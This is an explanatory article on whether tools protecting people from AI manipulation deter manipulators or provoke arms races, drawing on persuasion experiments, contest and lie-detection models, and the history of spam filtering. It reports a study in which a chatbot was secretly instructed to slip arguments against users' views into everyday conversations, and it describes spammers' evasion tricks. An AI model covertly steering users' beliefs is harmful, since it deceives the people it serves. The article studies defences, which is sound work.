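# Do tools that protect people from AI manipulation deter manipulators or start an arms race?

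## What AI manipulation achieves and what the defence tools do

AI manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by misleading them or by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. Fraudsters, advertisers, political campaigns and governments have reasons to try it. They usually use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and companies have responded with tools that help people notice, check or resist manipulation. How much these tools help depends partly on whether manipulators then give up or work harder.

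Most writers treat manipulation as a branch of persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. Jones and Bergen admit that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, since a speaker can mislead by carefully selecting true facts. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes that a statement is manipulative, whatever the speaker's intentions, if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. By that standard,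 a tool that catches only false statements will miss much manipulation.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind count every attempt to bypass a person's judgment as a harm, whether or not it works. They count a further harm if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or choice is bad for the person. A tool that makes attempts fail therefore prevents only the further harm, and people remain targets until the attempts stop.

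### The tools and what manipulators can do about them

An AI fact-checker looks for evidence on a claim and reports whether the evidence supports it. Some work on request, when a user pastes in a post or asks a question, and others attach notes to content automatically.

An advisor agent, which some researchers call a warden, is an AI that follows a conversation or feed in real time on the user's behalf and warns them when the other side appears to be manipulating them. Tarsney proposes something similar, with separate defensive systems that would detect misleading AI output and add context the reader lacks.

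Inoculation training, also known as prebunking, aims to teach people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. It shows them a false claim or a manipulative technique together with a refutation. No tool runs in the background afterwards, so people's protection depends on how well they remember the training.

Any of these tools can produce false positives, flagging honest content as manipulative. They can also make people more sceptical of everything, including what is true, instead of improving their discernment, the ability to tell true from false.

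The tools all harden people against manipulation, meaning they lower the chance that a given attempt works on a given person. Hardening may also discourage manipulators from trying. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which a would-be attacker holds back because success is unlikely. In deterrence by punishment, the attacker holds back for fear of the consequences of being caught, such as a fine, a lost account or a damaged reputation. Fact-checkers, advisor agents and training rely mostly on denial, although a fact-check that names a politician can also serve as punishment.

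A manipulator who runs into a defence can respond in four ways:

- make fewer attempts, or stop;
- carry on as before and accept less success;
- keep the goal and adopt new or costlier methods, for instance by replacing false claims with vague ones (substitution);
- keep the method and move to people or channels with less protection (displacement).

Only the first of these is deterrence. New methods can start an arms race, in which each side spends more or changes its methods because the other did.

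Whether a defence starts an arms race and whether it protects people are separate questions. Suppose a fraudster's messages bring in 100 victims a month and a filter cuts that to 20. The fraudster pays for better messages, the filter's maker retrains the filter, and after several rounds the number settles at 40. Both sides now spend more than they did at the start, but 60 fewer people lose money each month than before the filter. Or suppose the fraudster instead sends the same messages to people who have no filter. Then there is no arms race, but there may still be 100 victims a month.

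How hard a manipulator will fight for an audience depends on what that audience is worth, and therefore on how much AI persuasion achieves.

### What a persuasive chatbot achieves with a captive listener

The largest measurements come from two sets of experiments published together in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the typical set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the side the model argued. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting tuned for persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and those who were initially opposed 26.5 points. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained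 a month later.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion in real elections. In the United States, two months before the 2024 vote, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports a shift of about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point.

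Chatbots looked even stronger in a later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared them with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the chatbots beat them by 4.6 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots also affect behaviour. A short conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition under their own name.

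What makes AI persuasive matters for the defence tools. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to pack its argument with facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy tested, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, against 16.0% on average. But the inaccuracies do not seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise.

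In the debater study, listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A fact-checker could therefore help listeners spot false claims, but it may still leave much of the persuasion intact if people are swayed simply by the number of claims.

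These figures overstate what a manipulator would gain, for two reasons. First, they measure persuasion of every kind, much of it accurate and some of it perhaps good for the listener. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation specifically, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change beliefs and behaviour in experimental settings, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Second, the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

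The larger problem is that the researchers paid people to talk. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply an old point from political science, that voters have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. After including the cost of getting voters into a conversation, they estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, which was far easier to scale up.

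### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to work persuasion into conversations that people start for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file upload, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

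For 1,422 of them, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the plain assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance, since few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in everyday talk about work and money.

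Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the covert campaign, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the covert campaign gave no clear sign that its effect was building up.

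One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and added suggested topics about the economy to the home page, which raised the share to 60%. The other 40% never encountered the subject, even though the researchers were paying people to hold ten conversations a week.

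The rarity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain their weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who had at least one shifted by 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of users whose habits offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views moved no further. A likely explanation is that passing remarks have little persuasive effect. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

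Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because the same two models were very persuasive when they could argue openly. In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The covert assistant lacked a listener willing to spend ten minutes on its subject, and such listeners are scarce outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that put elections or voting at about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, as midterm elections approached.

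This is why manipulators may be limited more by access to people than by persuasive ability. Better arguments help only when someone is listening. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. In the basic income experiment, moving from a passing remark to a full conversation increased the effect by far more than that, though the scales are not strictly comparable. A manipulator with money to spend would probably gain more by buying attention than by making a model more persuasive.

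Pushing harder for attention also has a drawback, because people notice. Users of the covert assistant were somewhat more inclined to call it biased (0.12 standard deviations) and to feel that it was trying to persuade them (0.13). They also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not send detectably fewer messages or report detectably less trust. The open chatbot scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on trying to persuade, so a more forceful covert campaign would presumably have been easier to spot. Suspicion can also make the message less persuasive, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). A tool that helps people notice persuasion would make this trade-off worse for the manipulator.

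The experiment leaves several questions open. The researchers measured views within minutes of the open conversation but measured the covert effect at the end of eight weeks, when some of it may have faded. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, which narrows the gap between the two effects but doesn't close it. Nobody knows how long either effect lasted, because the researchers dropped a planned second survey when the first effect turned out so small. They also deliberately gave the model a mild instruction. A determined company could train a model specifically to persuade, feed it slanted sources, or tilt its answers across many topics at once, although outside auditors would find a broad tilt more easily. On the other hand, the soft topic and the weekly payments probably made persuasion easier than it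 would be in an election. Even so, an average shift of one point, if real, could decide a close vote.

The study also covers only one kind of manipulator, the owner of a chatbot that people already use for something else. An investment fraudster, by contrast, does not need to influence the average user and can write to thousands of strangers, then focus entirely on the few who answer. Those few have chosen to keep talking, which makes them much more like the paid participants in the survey experiments than like the people who asked Velez's assistant for help with their travel plans.

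## How defence changes what a manipulator gains and spends

The investment fraudster who writes to thousands of strangers is the easiest manipulator to model, because the fraudster wants money and can count it. Start with a fraudster who has a single method and can only use it or stop. Then

profit = N × s × v − C

where N is the number of people the fraudster targets, s is the success rate (the share of them who fall for it), v is what each success is worth to the fraudster, and C is the cost of running the campaign.

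Suppose a campaign reaches a million people, fools 2% of them, earns $1 from each person it fools and costs $11,000 to run. It brings in $20,000, for a profit of $9,000. If a defence tool halves the success rate, revenue drops to $10,000 and the campaign loses $1,000, so a fraudster who cares only about money quits.

The break-even success rate is C/(N × v), or 1.1% in this example. A tool that cuts success from 2% to 1.5% spares 5,000 people, but the fraudster still makes $4,000 and carries on. A smaller cut, from 1.2% to 1%, spares all 12,000 people who would otherwise have lost money, because the campaign becomes unprofitable and ends. The value of a small improvement in a tool therefore depends on the break-even rate, which defenders seldom know. Spam is one of the few cases where researchers have estimated it.

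A fine can produce the same loss without changing the success rate. A one-in-ten chance of a $90,000 fine costs the fraudster $9,000 on average, which wipes out the original profit. The distinction between denial and punishment goes back to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), a book on military strategy. Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence, which limits the damage when an attack comes anyway. The tool that cut success to 1.5% was a useful defence but did not deter the fraudster.

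The Irregular Warfare Center's *Communicative Deterrence* also relies on denial. It proposes protecting democracies from foreign disinformation by making the public more resilient. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the return on an operation falls as the public becomes harder to fool, until the adversary gets little or nothing and gives up. *Turning strategy into praxis* (2025), from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hostile acts short of war, warns that leaning too heavily on resilience and on avoiding escalation can invite hostile states to take advantage. Both views fit the formula, because resilience stops an operation only if it pushes the return below break-even. If a government spends little on an operation against a valuable target, the return may never fall that far.

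### When the manipulator can try harder

Most manipulators can also vary their effort. They can write more carefully, send follow-ups or hire people to answer replies. Let a be the attacker's effort, measured by what it costs, let d be the strength of the defence on the same scale, and let V be the value of the prize. Suppose the attacker succeeds with probability a/(a + d), so that effort equal to the defence gives even odds. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who published the idea in 1980. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) uses the same form to study competitors who keep adjusting to one another. The attacker's expected profit is

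V × a/(a + d) − a

An extra dollar of effort raises the expected winnings by V × d/(a + d)². The attacker should keep spending until that gain has fallen to one dollar, which happens when (a + d)² = V × d. The best level of effort is therefore

a = √(V × d) − d

and once d is as large as V, no amount of effort pays. With a prize of 100, the numbers come out as follows.

| Defence (d) | Attacker's effort (a) | Chance of success | Attacker's profit |
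|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Strengthening a weak defence makes the attacker put in more effort, until the defence equals a quarter of the prize. Beyond that, the attacker's effort falls. But the table shows that the attacker's chance of success keeps falling as the defence gets stronger, so in this model people are better off with a stronger defence even if it provokes more effort.

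The table also shows that we can't infer how often manipulators succeed from their effort alone. The attacker spends 16 against both a defence of 4 and a defence of 64, but succeeds 80% of the time against the weaker defence and 20% against the stronger.

The attacker's effort also rises and then falls in other models. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), effort peaks when the target is moderately vulnerable, at about 37% of the effort that the potential gain would justify, compared with 25% in the contest above. The paper defines the "Price of Deterrence" as the defence spending at which a rational attacker stops. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), the attacker gives up completely only when every vulnerable facility reaches its own threshold of protection, and the defender gains nothing from protecting them further.

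How suddenly the attacker stops depends on how the chance of success rises with effort. In the table, effort shrinks gradually to nothing. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) also covers contests in which effort has increasing returns, so a small effort achieves almost nothing. In these contests, the attacker must also check that the best available effort makes a profit. If doubling the effort quadruples its weight in the contest, the attacker drops out once the chance of success at that best effort falls below 50%. A long fraud that needs a convincing website, fake documents and weeks of conversation may work this way, in which case a defender could see no sign of weakening until the attempts stop.

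So far the defence has stayed fixed. Now suppose the defender can adjust it too, and loses 100 whenever the attacker succeeds. If the defence starts at 4 and the attacker's effort at 16, the defender does best to raise the defence to 24. The attacker responds with just under 25, and both sides settle at 25. This short arms race raises their combined spending from 20 to 50, but it also lowers the attacker's success rate from 80% to 50%.

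A defender with more at stake than the attacker can end the contest, but only by committing in advance. Suppose a successful manipulation earns the attacker 100 and makes the defender lose 200. If each side simply responds to the other, the defender spends about 44 and the attacker about 22, and the attacker succeeds a third of the time. The defender's expected losses and spending total about 111. If the defender instead commits to spending 100 whatever happens, the attacker doesn't attack, and the defender's total is only 100. With these formulas, full deterrence minimises that total when the harm is at least twice the attacker's gain. The commitment is politically hard to keep because the spending looks wasteful once attacks stop, but attackers return if the defender cuts it.

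### When the manipulator can buy a new method

A manipulator may do better to spend money on a new method that gets round the defence than on trying harder at an old one. For example, the fraudster whose success rate fell from 2% to 1% might be able to restore it to 2% with a different kind of message, which costs $8,000 once to develop. Revenue would return to $20,000, and after $11,000 in running costs and $8,000 in development costs the fraudster would keep $1,000. That is better than quitting, so the fraudster would switch to the new message, and people would be as exposed as they were before the tool existed. If the new message cost $25,000 to develop, the fraudster would lose $16,000 by switching, and would quit instead.

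The fraudster buys a new method when it costs less than the profit it restores. Against the milder tool, which cut success to 1.5%, the fraudster keeps the old method because it still earns $4,000, while upgrading would leave only $1,000. This fools 15,000 people. Against the tool that halved success, the fraudster upgrades and fools 20,000. The stronger tool does worse because the fraudster can no longer settle for a smaller profit from the old method. It would do better only if the new method cost more than $9,000.

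That limit depends on how long a method works and how many people it targets. A $25,000 method pays for itself if it works for three campaigns, or for a single campaign aimed at three million people. Defenders can therefore discourage new methods by updating quickly, which leaves each one less time to earn back its cost. Large operations will also upgrade where small ones quit, so a defence may reduce the number of manipulators but leave the best-funded ones active.

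*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer deciding whether to disguise a message. The simulated spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets past a filter and loses one point for each word added to disguise it. The spammer will therefore add up to 20 words, but leaves a message unchanged if it would need more. The test used 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list.

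A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages, then missed all 481 once the spammer had added innocent-looking words. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that works out how a spammer would disguise each message and looks for the result. It missed 93, about as many as the standard filter had missed before the spammer adapted, and flagged no legitimate email, while the standard filter had flagged two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

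When the two sides kept playing, the game never settled. The spammer adds words that the filter treats as innocent. The filter learns from the disguised spam that these words are suspicious, so the spammer drops them. Once little spam contains those words, the filter goes back to treating them as innocent, and the spammer uses them again. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the simulation ran. Unlike the contest with a stable end point, this is an arms race in which both sides keep adapting and neither gains a lasting advantage.

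These results depend on both sides knowing each other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it, found efficient ways to do so for simple filters, and demonstrated them on spam data. Secrecy therefore makes a new method harder to develop, but does not rule one out. It also has a drawback for the defender, because a tool that manipulators do not know about cannot deter them from trying, even if it can make their attempts fail.

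### What cheap AI does to the costs

AI can lower several of a manipulator's costs. Suppose the fraudster spends $8,000 of the $11,000 running cost on writing messages and answering replies, and $3,000 on accounts and delivery. If AI cuts the first amount by 90%, the running cost falls to $3,800 and the break-even success rate falls from 1.1% to 0.38%. A tool that halves the success rate would previously have made the fraudster quit, but the old method now still makes a profit of $6,200, so the fraudster carries on. The $25,000 upgrade remains too expensive.

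AI may also cut the cost of new methods. A model can write hundreds of variants of a message, and a manipulator with access to the defence tool can test each one against it. In this example, the fraudster buys the upgrade once its price drops below $10,000.

The cost of reaching people is less likely to fall. When Chen and colleagues included it, chatbots were only moderately cheaper than ordinary campaigning. Some defences, such as closing fake accounts, raise this cost, which AI does little to reduce.

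In the contest, making the attacker's effort cheaper has the same effect as weakening the defence. If AI lets the attacker buy four units of effort for the price of one, a defence of 100 works like a defence of 25 did before. The attacker who used to stay away now spends 25 and succeeds half the time, and full deterrence takes a defence of 400. If AI also cuts the cost of protection to a quarter, the defender's old budget buys a defence of 400 and the attacker stays away again. The outcome in this model depends on which side's costs fall faster, and a general fall in the price of AI does not determine that.

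### Audiences that learn to doubt

The discussion so far has assumed that a manipulator needs more resources to gain more. But a bigger lie may take no more resources than a small one, and in that case a more sceptical audience can lead the manipulator to tell worse lies.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender, such as a financial analyst, who addresses a crowd. Some listeners are naive and take every statement literally. The rest know how much the sender exaggerates and subtract that amount. The sender wants the average response to exceed the truth by an amount b. If a share α of the audience is naive, the sender exaggerates by b/α.

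Say an analyst wants the market to value a share at $10 more than it is worth. If half the investors are naive, the analyst overstates the value by $20. If training leaves only a tenth of investors naive and the rest sceptical, the analyst overstates it by $100. The average valuation is $10 too high either way, so the analyst loses nothing, but each naive investor's error is five times larger after the training. In the version Kartik and colleagues solve, the harm to a person grows with the square of the error, so the total harm to naive investors also rises fivefold. If harm grew only in proportion to the error, the total would stay the same.

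This is the bleakest result in the theory for anyone who wants to train the public, but it assumes that lying costs nothing, that claims have no upper limit, and that naive listeners believe any number, however absurd. Real people who would believe a $20 exaggeration might well reject a $100 one. Kartik and colleagues also solve a case where every listener is sophisticated and lying has a cost k that rises with the square of the lie. The exaggeration then always stays below b/k, so doubling the cost of lying halves the limit. Making listeners more sceptical can therefore increase exaggeration while making lies more costly reduces it, which is a reason to combine training with penalties.

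Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, applied a similar idea to governments, but assumed that citizens want to behave like everyone else as well as support a government that performs well. Those who see through the propaganda still go along with it to some extent, because they expect the credulous to. Suppose a quarter of citizens believe everything and people give three times as much weight to matching others as to judging the government correctly. By Little's formula, the informed citizens then act 43% as though they believed the propaganda, and the public as a whole 57%. If training cuts the credulous share to a tenth, the figure for the whole public falls to 31%, which is a real gain but proportionally smaller than the cut in the credulous share.

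The government keeps producing propaganda when fewer citizens are credulous. If the credulous citizens think manipulation is impossible, the amount of propaganda does not depend on how many of them there are. If they think it is possible but unlikely, the government generally produces more when there are fewer of them. Too much propaganda makes these citizens suspicious, but the government has less reason to avoid this when there are fewer of them whose trust it could lose. It produces propaganda even when no citizens are credulous. Citizens cannot see how much there is, so they discount for the amount they expect, and a government that stopped would look worse than it was. This does not happen in the contest, where an attempt with no chance of success brings no benefit.

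### Tools that catch some of the lies

Unlike general scepticism, a fact-checker flags particular statements. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, illustrate the effect of such flagging with politicians who always want a war and voters who want one only if it is justified. Suppose voters put the chance that a war is justified at one in three, and will support it if that chance reaches one half. The politicians always call a justified war justified. They can also call an unjustified war justified half the time, and voters who know this will still be barely willing to support it.

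If a fact-checker catches a quarter of the lies, a claim that survives the check is more believable than before, so the politicians can lie more often. They lie about two-thirds of unjustified wars instead of half. The fact-checker catches a quarter of those lies, so voters still support half of all unjustified wars. That share stays the same when the fact-checker catches half the lies, because the politicians then lie every time. It falls only if detection improves further, since the politicians can't lie any more often.

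So a mediocre detector may achieve nothing here, whereas even a weak defence reduced success in the contest. The results differ because this model assumes that the politicians face no penalty for extra lies, even those that are caught, and that they commit in advance to a rate of lying that the voters know. Min and Ederer note that Dziuda and Salas (2018) found that detection reduces lying when the sender cannot make such a commitment. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025) finds both effects in one model, where better detection increases lying while detectors are weak and reduces it once they are strong. The model also allows for false positives, which make it best to build a detector that catches fewer lies than it could.

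People in a laboratory experiment did not behave as Min and Ederer's model predicts. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler had 240 students play a version of the game for money, with a ball of uncertain colour in place of the war. A computer flagged false messages with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the group. Senders did not lie more when detection was better, so fact-checking helped the receivers. Samad and Rentschler suggest that people dislike lying or are less calculating than the theory requires.

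*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) points to another reason. Most participants asked to persuade someone told the truth even when lying paid better, because they wrongly believed the truth would be more convincing. Neither finding offers much reassurance about career fraudsters, who have presumably got over any dislike of lying and learned from experience which messages work.

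Manipulators can also stop making checkable claims. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), under the arrangement that is best for the listener, senders with a strong case make precise, truthful claims. Senders with a weak case imitate them and risk an inspection, while those in the middle say something vague that nobody inspects. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, conclude that as checking gets easier, a sender first gives the public less information, then falsifies the evidence, and finally turns to repression. They explain the vagueness by saying that bold claims attract scrutiny. But in their equations, checking is worth most to people whom the message has left unsure, which fits poorly with that explanation, so the order of steps is more a hypothesis to test than a firm prediction.

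### Manipulators who want something else

All these models need a definition of success, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Little's essay *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive* lists reasons to spread falsehoods that don't depend on people believing them. The Macedonian teenagers who wrote false stories about the 2016 American election earned thousands of dollars a month from advertising. They needed clicks and shares, so a fact-check that made readers doubt a story but left them curious enough to click would not have reduced their income. For them, s in the profit formula is the fraction of people who click, and a tool has to lower that fraction to have any effect.

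Authoritarian leaders sometimes make subordinates repeat absurd claims as a test of loyalty. The test works better when the claim is obviously false, since repeating a plausible one proves little. A fact-checker who exposes the lie could therefore make it more useful to the leader.

Russian operations around the 2016 election aimed to help Donald Trump and to stir up existing disputes over subjects such as policing and vaccines. A false story that half the country angrily debunks may serve the second aim. A state may also keep paying for a campaign that persuades hardly anyone, because it has no sales figures to show that the campaign is losing money. The break-even point then depends on what the officials who approve the budget believe, so a defence will deter them only if they find out that it works.

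## Spam filters and the spammers' response

Spammers, unlike governments, have sales figures, and researchers have occasionally obtained them, so spam is an unusually well-measured case of manipulators facing a defence. Spam is unsolicited bulk email. Some of it is plain advertising, but much of it misleads, and phishing always does, since it imitates a bank, a shop or an employer to get people's passwords or money.

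A spam filter keeps messages from reaching people but does not make people harder to fool. The success rate in the profit formula is therefore the share of messages that arrive multiplied by the share of recipients who then fall for them.

### How filters work and how spammers got round them

Early filters relied on blocklists, which are lists of the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam. A mail server looks up the address of the machine trying to deliver a message and refuses the connection if the address is listed. This works well against a spammer with a few machines. Spammers therefore turned to botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had infected with malware, so that the spam came from thousands of addresses with no record of sending it.

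The blocklists became faster in turn. In spring 2008, researchers watched a botnet called Storm and compared its machines with one large blocklist. Of the 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within 90 minutes. But a list protects only the mail providers that use it, and many small providers seemed to have no effective protection.

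Filters based on word statistics, which spread in the early 2000s, examine the message instead of the sender. If a word appears in 10% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 100. The filter combines the figures for all the words. Spammers responded with misspellings such as "VIagrA", or put their text inside a picture, where text-only filters would miss it. They also padded messages with words common in legitimate mail, the trick that defeated the standard filter in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues. Padding still works more than twenty years later. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found over a million phishing emails whose hidden, harmless text had got them past both traditional and AI-based filters.

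Email also lets anyone write any name in the "from" line, a weakness that sender authentication addresses. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail or adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and the receiving server checks the list or signature. This stops strangers from passing off mail as coming from the bank's domain. But fraudsters can register and authenticate a similar-looking domain, or send through a service that spam filters trust. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, describes spammers who used OpenAI's team-invitation feature to send spam from genuine OpenAI addresses.

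Free webmail accounts offered spammers another trusted route, and Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) describes how mail companies tried to block it. Yahoo had 2.5 million sign-ups a day in 2011 and closed a quarter of them immediately and another quarter within a week. To stop programs from opening accounts, mail companies had introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles in which the user types out distorted letters. Spammers tried image-recognition software, then offered free pornography to people who would solve the puzzles for them, and finally hired workers in low-wage countries. The advertised price of solving a thousand CAPTCHAs fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009. Meanwhile, the puzzles had become so hard that many honest users failed them.

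The big webmail companies also had millions of users who could press a "spam" button. A model that learns from these reports can recognise a new campaign soon after the first recipients complain. Spammers began casting "not spam" votes in response. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, 63% of all "not spam" votes came from users who had never cast a "spam" vote.

In all these cases, spammers substituted one method for another, and the market for solving CAPTCHAs shows why they could afford to keep doing so. Specialists sold the service to everyone and competed on price, so no spammer had to develop a way around the puzzles alone. A defender estimating whether a new method would pay for itself should therefore count all the spammers who might buy it.

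### What a million messages earned

The researchers who watched Storm also measured its sales. They took control of a small part of the botnet's command chain and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to their own copy of the advertised shop. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no payment details.

Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million of these messages for an online pharmacy. They led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Mail servers rejected about three-quarters of the messages, so there was roughly one attempted purchase for every 3 million messages accepted. Some of the accepted messages will have ended up in junk folders.

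*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), the paper that the blog post summarises, uses this result to show how low a response rate can be for spam to remain profitable. The observed rate was one in 3 million, so if the campaign made money, its break-even rate was even lower.

Whether the spam made money depends on who was sending it. The seller of the pills would probably have kept about half the takings, so an advertiser who hired a botnet at the going price would have paid a little under $80 per million messages and earned $3.93. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. Their main cost would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers, however much spam they sent.

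These two kinds of sender would respond very differently to a filter that halves delivery. The most an advertiser could afford to pay a botnet would fall from $3.93 to $1.97 per million emails, so a sending service that charged $3 would lose the customer. The researchers roughly estimated that the whole network produced $3.5 million in sales a year, of which perhaps $1.75 million would go to the botnet's owner. If the programmers cost $300,000, halving delivery would cut the owner's profit from $1.45 million to $575,000, but continuing would still be profitable. Delivery would have to fall by more than four-fifths before the owner lost money, and until then the owner could recover some of the loss by sending more. The researchers warned against generalising from one campaign, of which they saw about 1.5%.

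The shops could also survive a large drop in sales. A presentation by Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studied the trade, breaks down a spam-advertising programme's revenue into 70.8% direct costs, 12.8% indirect costs and 16.3% profit. Such programmes supply the goods, handle payments and pay independent advertisers a commission of 25% to 60%. If direct costs shrink in line with sales and indirect costs stay the same, a programme can lose about 56% of its sales before it stops making a profit. Much of the risk from better filters falls on the advertisers, who earn nothing when their messages don't arrive. About a tenth of them brought in 80% of the revenue, so a filter could drive out most advertisers without reducing sales much.

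Rao and Reiley estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they worked for took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. In the contest model, a defender with so much more at stake than the attacker should spend enough to deter the attacker completely. But no single defender bore the $20 billion. A mail company gains an advantage over its competitors by improving its own filter, but shutting down a botnet helps those competitors just as much. Companies therefore had a stronger commercial reason to protect inboxes than to deter spammers.

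### Do better filters increase the amount of spam?

Filters might even lead spammers to send more. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, compares spammers to fishing boats. Each boat that joins a fishery leaves fewer fish for the others, and each spam message leaves less of the recipient's attention for the rest. New spammers keep joining until the average one makes no profit. A better filter blocks more spam from every sender, so any message that gets through arrives in a less crowded inbox and is more likely to attract a buyer. The article concludes that this draws in more spam.

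For example, suppose sending spam costs $10 per million messages, and recipients spend $1,000 a day on what it advertises, however many messages they see. Spammers will send 100 million messages a day, the volume at which their costs equal their revenue. If filters then block three-quarters of the messages, recipients still spend $1,000 a day, so spammers still send 100 million, of which 25 million arrive.

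The volume sent can rise only if inboxes were so crowded that people were missing offers they would have accepted. If clearing the inboxes raises spending to $1,500, spammers send 150 million messages a day, 50% more than before the filters, and 37.5 million arrive.

If inboxes are not crowded, filters can have the opposite effect. Suppose a million messages cost $10 to send and earn $20 if they are all delivered, whatever else is in the inbox. Once filters block three-quarters of them, they earn only $5, so every spammer stops sending.

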